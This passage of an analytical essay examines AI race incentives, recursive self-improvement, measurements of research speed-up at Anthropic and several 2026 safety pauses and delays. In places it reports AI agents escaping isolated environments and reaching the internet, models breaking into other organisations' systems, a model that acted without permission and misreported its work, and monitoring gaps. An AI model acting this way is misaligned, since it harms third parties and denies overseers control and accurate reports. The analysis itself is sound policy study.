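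The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies will face the same temptation to be lenient as New York's garages if the companies can choose their evaluators and replace strict ones. The garages inspected cars on the state's behalf, but they became more lenient when customers could easily go elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar finding from finance, where credit ratings rose after a third agency began competing to rate companies' bonds. American nuclear operators can't switch evaluators in this way because INPO has no competitors.

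## How do incentives change when a tool helps build its successor?

New York's garages deal with customers and nuclear operators deal with inspectors, but an AI developer can benefit from a new model before anyone outside the company knows it exists, by having it help with research on the next one. If each model helps to build a more capable successor, the result is a loop called recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei says today's models can't yet run the full form of this loop, in which no human takes part.

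### From one model to the next

The loop starts when a company gives a newly trained model to its own researchers, who use it to write code, run experiments and check results. The changes that work go into the next training run, which starts sooner or produces a better model as a result. The researchers switch to that model when it is ready.

Much of this already happens, as Tallinn predicted in 2011. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Models have also become better at the routine parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top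 of the scale fifteen months later.

A developer can use a new model to help build the next one before its rivals can. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had still not released in early November. Rivals can use a model to write their own code once it is on sale, but until then, those who judge the race by released products will underestimate how far behind they are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress of this kind can make pacing break down.

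The loop also changes how much each precaution sets a developer back. A company that delays a release loses sales, but it can keep using the model for research, so the delay weakens its position less than it used to. Limits on internal use set it back more, because they slow down every later model. A developer could therefore seem cautious to its customers while its research went ahead at full speed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models (those at the leading edge of capability) and also delayed the full internal deployment of one.

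### An illustration of compounding

Suppose a company using its first model needs 16 weeks of research to build a successor. Every successor takes the same amount of research, but each new model makes that research 25% faster than the one before. These numbers are made up to show how the loop works.

| Model helping with the research | Research speed | Weeks to build the next model | Share of a new model lost by stopping for a week |
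|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 16.0 | 6% |
| Second | 1.25 | 12.8 | 8% |
| Third | 1.56 | 10.2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 1.95 | 8.2 | 12% |
| Fifth | 2.44 | 6.6 | 15% |

A week's work is 6% of a new model at the start and 15% by the fifth model, so a one-week pause comes to give up more than twice as much progress, even though the calendar delay is the same. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes the ordinary disadvantage of waiting, which is that rivals can use each week to win over customers, investors and researchers. If gains compound, lost progress adds to that disadvantage, and the progress lost in a week's pause keeps growing.

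Customers also fall further behind the company's newest model. Say the company spends 12 weeks testing each model before release. Customers get the first model before its successor exists, but by the time they get the fifth, the company has built two more.

The speedup in the example can't continue forever, because an endless series of models would then take only 80 weeks in total. The work that people still do could slow it down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only five times as fast.

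Research may also get harder. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises arguments by Ramez Naam, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each further improvement in AI takes more money and effort to find. If every successor in the example needed 25% more research than the last, the next model would always take 16 weeks. But a developer that expects its gains to compound will still value every week highly, even if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

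### Checks that don't reach an internal model

Customers complain when a released model writes faulty code, and some of them leave. If an internal model does it, the company's own staff notice, but they also depend on the model to finish their work on time. Kwon and Casper note that journalists and competitors can't examine an internal model.

Legal duties are weaker here too. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported required risk assessments for commercially released models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block either step.

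Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" for SB 53, a California AI safety law, alongside its more demanding voluntary policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of the duty uncertain. The paper suggests this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code.

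Selling shares adds one outside check, since investors can sue over false statements. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes an amended filing that Anthropic made before its stock market listing. In the filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress attributable to AI. The threshold comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. An OpenAI employee wrote the post in a personal capacity.

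### How fast is the loop running?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise the work that counts as led by Claude, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also said that month that it had seen no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, then published its own findings on 5 November. It had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of the company's staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index that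 Anthropic compiles from many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Other figures from the same company are much larger, because they count different things.

| Measurement at Anthropic | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per day, spring 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8 times | Amount of code |
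| Staff estimates, October 2026 | About 12 times | How productive each person feels with the best internal model |
| Work that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | Share of research and development |
| METR's judgement, October 2026 | About 2 times | Rate at which models improve |

Researchers can produce much more code without making proportionally more progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates that eight times as much code means coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

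The estimate of 12 times comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had warned in February that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. It was having trouble measuring the speed-up any other way, because the developers and tasks that AI might help most were dropping out of its experiment.

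The 26% fits METR's finding if Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead. If Claude did its 26% instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research, it would also have to make the other 74% go about one and a half times as fast. Staff told METR that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people, and little from AI working alone.

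September's statement is harder to reconcile with November's, but they don't directly contradict each other. The estimates rose as newer models were added. Mowshowitz cites a figure of at least 1.5 from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 from a later one for Haiku 5.5. Adding unreleased models raised the figure to 1.9. All three are within METR's confidence interval, and a doubling visible in October's data might not have looked sustained in September.

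KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August, "overall understates" how fast progress was accelerating. In May, METR (2026) had judged that a previous Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR look, but anyone who had relied on the company's own reports would have thought it was moving more slowly than it was.

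METR's estimate could be wrong too. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI, a research institute, links an earlier industry-wide acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But they first appeared in late 2024, within METR's comparison period, so they probably don't explain all of the later speed-up. Some sceptics quoted in Hyperdimensional credit Anthropic's enormous spending on computing power. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, but steady growth in computing power could still account for much of the progress itself.

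Readers can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. The second reason is fair, since publishing ways to speed up research could make the danger worse. But it also gives a company stronger grounds for withholding evidence from outsiders as it learns more about speeding up the loop.

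Whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold depends on similar judgements. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has. But if AI caused 80% of a total speed-up of 1.9 times, the speed-up attributable to AI is about 1.7 times. Anthropic makes this calculation itself, and it has a reason to prefer the lower number if crossing the threshold means more precautions.

### Fourteen days, or ninety

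In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run and a new rule on using models for AI research. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on future models, CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may get longer. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. An agency could extend that, according to Freedom Bunker's unsigned article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

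The rule applies only to the new model, so older models can carry on with the research in the meantime. It therefore costs less than 14 days of progress. The time lost is

wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

In the illustration above, each new model makes research 25% faster. The old model takes 14 days to do what the new one would do in 11.2, so a 14-day wait sets research back 2.8 days. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back 12 to 18 days. If a new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would set it back a week and the legal one 30 to 45 days. The rule therefore causes little delay while each model is only a little better than the last, and more when a model makes a large jump, which is when people most need time to study it.

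Two weeks is long enough to notice some problems. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, took about a week to flag the Hugging Face break-in. But a model that had learned to hide a fault could easily behave well for two weeks, and perhaps for 90 days.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it keeps to the rule. The essay doesn't say that anyone will record or publish which jobs used the new model. Earlier that autumn, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objected more broadly to speed limits on self-improvement. It argued that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but a data centre training a new AI looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

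A waiting period is easier to check than a speed, at least for an evaluator who can see the company's computing records. The evaluator could look for capability research that used the model before the period ended, but would also have to know when the period began. The company decides when a model has finished training, and it could use a partly trained version before then unless the rule covered that too.

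The exemption for safety work is harder to police. A method that stops a model from faking its test results is safety work, but it also makes the model better at programming. Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, and its researchers will want the newest model for all their work. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge doubtful cases. The exemption still has a good purpose, because it gives safety researchers a two-week head start with the best tool available.

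Rivals don't have to wait. In June, Anthropic itself argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads. The 14-day wait is too short to do that by itself, so other companies should find it easy to copy, but those that don't will gain a few days on every model. A law would remove that advantage among American developers, but it wouldn't slow a Chinese one. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government testing, evaluators and a long wait more easily than a small one trying to catch up.

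Amodei says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete ..." (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Why build it anyway?

Jeff Clune, an AI researcher, recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. He takes the danger seriously, and has co-written a paper in *Science* calling for AI safety to get higher priority. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has lost sleep over the question for years and gives three reasons for going ahead.

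He thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. Superintelligence could cure diseases, end poverty and provide free education, and most of those benefits would go to people outside the company. This is a strong argument for building such AI eventually, but a much weaker one for building it as fast as possible, because a delay only postpones most of the benefits. If they would last a century at a steady rate, waiting a year would lose about 1% of them. The wait would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. But people who died during that year would miss the benefits, and Clune writes about parents losing children to leukaemia. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also take the harm of delay seriously, and recommend preparing now for a slowdown that may become necessary.

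Clune also believes that humanity will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so people who care about safety should be among those who build it. Even if he is right, another well-funded company may make it arrive sooner. In his essay, he doesn't weigh that harm against the good the company's precautions might do. If every researcher who trusts their own intentions accepts his argument, together they help make his prediction come true.

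His third reason is that self-improving systems can make AI safer. He and others at the company have helped develop methods, such as Rainbow Teaming and Automated Capability Discovery, that automatically search a model for surprising abilities and failures so that developers can fix them. These methods could find faults that human testers would miss.

But the loop may speed up safety research less than it speeds up everything else. METR measured its doubling on well-specified tasks, where a computer can score the result. Some safety work fits that description, such as finding an input that makes a model misbehave, but no program can score a judgment about whether a well-behaved model has good aims. If AI made capability research twice as fast and safety research only one and a half times as fast, safety work that used to keep up would leave a quarter of each year's progress uncovered.

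Clune had worked on this kind of AI for years before he founded a company to build it, so his financial stake probably doesn't explain his views, but it does give him a reason not to change them. He promises that the company will put safety first and do more safety work as its systems become more powerful, but he names no test result or level of risk that would make the company stop.

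## What have AI companies done when caution was costly?

Other founders besides Clune have promised to put safety first. Such promises are easy to make before safety conflicts with sales or with staying ahead. By the end of 2026, the leading AI companies had faced that conflict often enough to show how they behave when it arises.

An early example of caution came in February 2019, when OpenAI released only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Tech Trenches notes that Dario Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2. OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers at Brown University had published a model of the same size. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so waiting cost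 it little.

The companies that made the decisions of 2026 had customers, investors and close rivals.

| Decision | What prompted it | What it cost | What outsiders could check | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages, 2019 | Fear of fake news and spam | Little | Whether the full model was public | Researchers elsewhere built a copy |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Doubt that pausing alone would help | No sales, but perhaps some trust | The text of the policy | No clear response |
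| Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos, February to June | Its skill at attacking software | Much of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | The restriction from April, but not the wait before it | Caught up to some extent |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The Hugging Face break-in | About two weeks of some training | Very little | Anthropic called for the whole industry to slow down |
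| OpenAI pauses training and some internal use, September | A model that reached the internet | 11 days | Some of the flaws, but not the repairs | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | An October launch | That the model wasn't on sale | Anthropic and Google released models |
| Google keeps releasing Gemini 4 models, October and November | Presumably ordinary competition | Nothing obvious | The releases, but not all the testing behind them | Anthropic released two more models |
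| Anthropic delays its next training run, November to January | A higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks, partly recovered | A brief mention in its prospectus | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence |
| Anthropic holds back general releases, autumn | Weak filters against misuse | Later launches | Hardly anything | Too early to tell |

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

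Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that commitment. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace.

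This is close to Karnofsky's argument for staying in the race, and it is partly reasonable. A company that stops while four others continue removes only its own share of the danger. But the old pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on what rivals did. Under the new condition, a company doesn't have to pause when the race is close, which is when several of the models of racing predict the most danger. If three companies are nearly level and all follow the new rule, none of them pauses.

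A company also has to judge its own lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. If it would rather carry on, it can always suppose that a competitor has a better model in private.

In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and he still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects in thezvi that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice if he is wrong. Nobody outside the company can check when its chief executive ought to change his mind. The 2023 policy was easier to check because it tied a pause to measured abilities and particular safeguards, so an employee or a journalist could ask whether the company had met its own conditions.

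### Holding back Mythos

By Amodei's account, Anthropic was already holding back its most capable model in the month it dropped the pledge. It announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 but gave only selected organisations access, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In an October post on X, quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei said the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

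If he is right, this was the most expensive decision in the table. Most of the potential victims were also strangers to Anthropic. Someone who used Mythos to break into a hospital's computers, for example, would have harmed the hospital and its patients far more than the company, and many paying customers would have liked the model sooner. Under the accident model, a company guided only by its own losses would take too little care here.

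From April, outsiders could see that Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos to everyone. Their only evidence that the wait began in February is Amodei's account, which he gave months later while defending the company's record. Nobody can observe how large a lead the company would have had if it had released the model straight away.

Anthropic probably gave up less of its lead in research than in sales, because its own researchers could use Mythos while customers waited. Amodei writes in his November essay of giving up parts of a "commercial lead".

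The restriction also worked less well than Anthropic intended. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. If a company doesn't secure a model it holds back, some of the risk remains even though the company has given up the sales.

Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back is more consistent with its new policy than it first appears. Redwood Research expects a "rushed reasonable developer" to spend more on safety when it has a bigger lead, and Anthropic believed it was several months ahead. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up part of a lead, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it were level with OpenAI or slightly behind.

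Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. He also thinks circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Permission to match a careless rival

OpenAI made its precautions depend on other developers before Anthropic did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which contains its rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would announce the adjustment publicly.

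Whether that last condition can be met depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a rival has released a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack. An attacker who can already use that model gains little from a second one, so a careful company that relaxes its own filters adds little danger. Relaxing them might also do some good, since strict filters block people who defend computer systems too, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July.

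The argument is much weaker for accidents, because one company's accident doesn't prevent another's. Suppose a careless rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful company's system has an independent 1% chance with full safeguards or a 4% chance with cheaper ones. The chance of at least one disaster is then 10.9% with full safeguards and 13.6% with the cheaper ones. Relaxing the safeguards adds 2.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 3 points it would add if the rival didn't exist. In the summer's incidents, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into different organisations' systems, and an attack by one company's model did not reduce the harm to another's victims.

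A clause like OpenAI's can also lower standards across an industry. If one company relaxes its safeguards to match the least careful developer, a third can cite both and do the same. Similarly, in Polborn's model, every player ends up with the loosest restrictions that any of them chooses. OpenAI's promise to announce any change would at least let outsiders see this happening.

Promises to slow down can also depend on rivals. According to Tech Trenches, a slowdown pledge that Anthropic made in June 2026 applied only if every rival did the same, so Anthropic would never have to keep it. That is a little too harsh, because rivals sometimes do respond to each other, but a company that makes such a promise doesn't have to slow down until every rival agrees. Mathur reports that Amodei now considers voluntary commitments insufficient, partly because one company that ignores safety standards could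 endanger the public even if most others follow them.

### OpenAI's pauses

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models the company was preparing to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It launched GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, in early September.

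The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally for work that involves tools, such as running code or searching files. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

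OpenAI paused frontier model training over security concerns and resumed it after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found new flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some of these let agents escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed what it found, and that no agent found an easy route to the internet that also hid its activity from the company's monitoring.

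The tests also helped people outside OpenAI. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in a lot of web software, and attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on other people's machines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers had fixed the code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

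In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI paused without knowing what standards its rivals were following. The pause lasted only eleven days, but each day probably set OpenAI back more than a day's delay to a future model would have, because its researchers also lost much of the use of their best tools.

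*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the last full week of September, while the training pause was in force. Releasing finished models didn't contradict the pause, because the danger OpenAI had found was in its research environments. But customers and anyone else who judged OpenAI's speed by its product launches would have seen no sign of the pause.

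Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. Anthropic had presumably planned the launch well before then and may not have known about the pause, so the timing isn't good evidence that it took advantage of OpenAI.

Rivals also could not easily tell when the pause had ended. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks a competitor relying on public statements could have believed that training was still paused. A late announcement hides progress from rivals, just as keeping a model unreleased does.

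Outside checks covered only part of what OpenAI had done. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The review makes it more believable that the problems were real, but OpenAI itself decided it was safe to start again.

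### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as an improvement on the model it had launched a few weeks earlier, but decided not to. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, in internal tests, the new model was more persistent than its predecessor and less likely to leave a task half finished. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was less reliable at explaining what it had done. Jain told the Journal that it is difficult to make an agent persist despite obstacles and still stay within its permissions.

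Most of these faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers first. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, says OpenAI intended to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. A programmer who asks an agent to tidy one folder doesn't want it to change others and then misreport what it did. Customers would have noticed, and some would have left. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a launch when a model performs badly in ways its customers care about. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would respond to dangers to people who aren't its customers, although an agent that exceeds its permissions can harm them too, as happened to Hugging Face.

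How much OpenAI loses depends on what happens to the model. News reports differ on whether the company delayed, shelved or cancelled it. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI will look for the cause of the faults and keep refining the underlying model, and that this work may contribute to later versions of GPT-6. If so, OpenAI has lost some months of sales of an improved product but very little of the research behind it, and it still sells the original GPT-6 Astra.

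OpenAI was also under a good deal of scrutiny that week. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI's annual conference for software developers was about to start. Releasing a model with known faults of this kind would have been unusually embarrassing. The tests may still have mattered, but the company might have applied a lower standard in a quieter month.

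### Google carries on

Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models in October and November, even though it had just disclosed break-ins by one of its own models and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's call for a slower pace.

A release doesn't by itself show that a company was careless. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google's changes to its Gemini family over the year as incremental. Small changes give some reassurance about a new model's abilities but, as Rohin Shah pointed out, much less about its inclination to misbehave. Several companies had just found that their models misbehaved during testing, so a small gain in ability was less reassuring than usual.

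Google also acted much like the companies that had announced pauses. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, then Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released Sol and Luna during its own pause. All three companies kept selling new models, which none of them had promised to stop doing.

Still, Google had more to gain than usual from carrying on, because OpenAI had given up its October launch and companies that wanted a new model that month had one fewer to choose from. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the frontier now belongs to Anthropic and OpenAI and that others will find it hard to catch up. If he is right, a pause by the two leaders gives Google a chance to close the gap. The leaders know this, so they will be less willing to pause for long. But a company that is well behind adds less to the danger at the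 frontier, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model almost all of that danger would come from the leading company.

Outsiders can't tell whether Google was being careful unless they know which test results would have made it hold back a Gemini 4 model. No company's release dates can show which results would have stopped a release.

### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident or to any credible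 concern that one had occurred.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led OpenAI by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. The same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

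The real loss is probably smaller. Rojas points to a footnote where Amodei says that smaller-scale research is continuing and will recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If it recovered a third, the company would lose four weeks. Anthropic can also put the computing power it had set aside to other uses in the meantime. Suppose a week of pretraining would have been worth $100 million to the company, and the best alternative use of the same machines is worth $70 million. Each week of delay then costs $30 million.

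One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be part of the normal cycle. Anthropic could have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on the later stages of their training. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay, since Amodei had announced it so publicly. That is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that he invented the delay, but an employee wouldn't have much to expose if the delay just happened to suit the company's schedule.

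A more favourable reader pointed out that Anthropic had taken other expensive steps at the same time. Mathur reports that it is moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its senior technical leaders, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Rojas says the earlier group moved indefinitely, so these moves may slow capability research for much longer than six weeks.

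Some of that spending also protects Anthropic's own property. A thief who copied the model's weights could use the model without paying, and a competitor could learn from the company's research secrets. Anthropic would have reason to spend much of that money even if it ignored harm to other people.

Tech Trenches, the delay's most thorough critic, complains that outsiders can't check either date. This is mostly right, although METR was inside the company until 29 October and may have seen the original plan. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture as Anthropic's outside evaluators. If they have seen the schedule and Anthropic lets them publish the date, they could settle the question.

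Tech Trenches also found the delay in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public. In the risk section of the version filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic also warned there that safety measures could reduce revenue and "slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In Tech Trenches' view, the company had disclosed the delay to investors as a risk and then presented it to the public as leadership on safety.

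Both descriptions can be true, since a sacrifice for safety is a risk to shareholders. The prospectus makes the delay more believable, as Tech Trenches accepts, and shows that Anthropic had decided on it at least five weeks before the essay. It is weaker evidence of how much the delay cost, because companies list many possible losses in a prospectus, including unlikely ones, to avoid being sued for omitting a risk.

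Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's announcements about danger tend to come close to product launches and fundraising. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and the November essay came eleven days after the stock market listing. This is weak evidence of deliberate timing, as the writer partly admits. Anthropic was launching something roughly once a month, and if launches are 30 days apart, about two-thirds of all dates fall within ten days of one.

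Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise can't show what investors thought the delay would cost, because funds tracking MSCI's share indexes had to buy the stock that day. Investors had also been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for a month, so the price should already have reflected much of it. Tech Trenches, which put the rise that morning at about 7%, mentions the index funds but still concludes that investors didn't regard six weeks as a cost.

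The objection about products is harder to answer. Every model Anthropic sold before the essay was still on sale afterwards. Scripps News notes that Anthropic kept updating Mythos and Fable while it paused general releases, and that it has to satisfy Wall Street as well as keep its safety values. A delay to pretraining in November mainly reduces sales of a model that would have come out months later, if at all, so it costs the company much less now than withdrawing a popular product would.

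The hold on general releases comes closer to that kind of sacrifice. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed some launches because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it improved its monitoring. Some news coverage, including Johnson's, conflated these decisions with the delay to pretraining, but they affect different models and have different costs. The company loses income immediately when it can't sell a finished model. Customers don't benefit much from better misuse filters and often find them annoying, so delaying launches to improve them mainly protects other people. Unfortunately, this is also the decision Anthropic has published the least about, and it hasn't given names or dates for the postponed launches.

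This evidence makes it likely that Anthropic did delay its next model and accepted some loss. The size of the loss is uncertain, and "very substantial" is Amodei's own description. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". The delay is stronger evidence for that claim than an ordinary product decision would be, but weaker than Mythos, where the wait was longer and partly visible to outsiders.

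OpenAI published its proposal to limit superintelligence on the same day, but announced no delay of its own. In their essay, Altman and Brockman say that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and that competition gives people choices and helps prevent any one group from gaining too much power. Tech Trenches reports that OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that OpenAI asks every other frontier developer to make the same commitment. The essay sets no threshold or date and names nobody to enforce the limits, so OpenAI has not yet had to give anything up to keep its commitment.

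Anthropic has to make its next decision in January. Amodei says the delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic alone decides what counts as enough progress.

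## Which outside pressures make caution pay?

Anthropic will decide in January whether it has made enough progress, but outsiders can change what it stands to gain or lose. Courts and insurers can make a developer pay for more of the harm its tools cause. Governments can reduce the reward for being first by holding every developer to the same limits. Auditors and regulators can make a developer's conduct easier to see, so that customers, investors and staff can respond to it.

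### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm its tool causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

If the company in the accident model had a failure, it would lose $10 million and other people would lose $990 million. The best level of care costs about $6.9 million a run. If a court treats that as reasonable care, the company spends that much, because spending less would risk having to pay for all of the harm. Strict liability leads to the same spending, because the company then counts all of the harm when deciding how much to spend.

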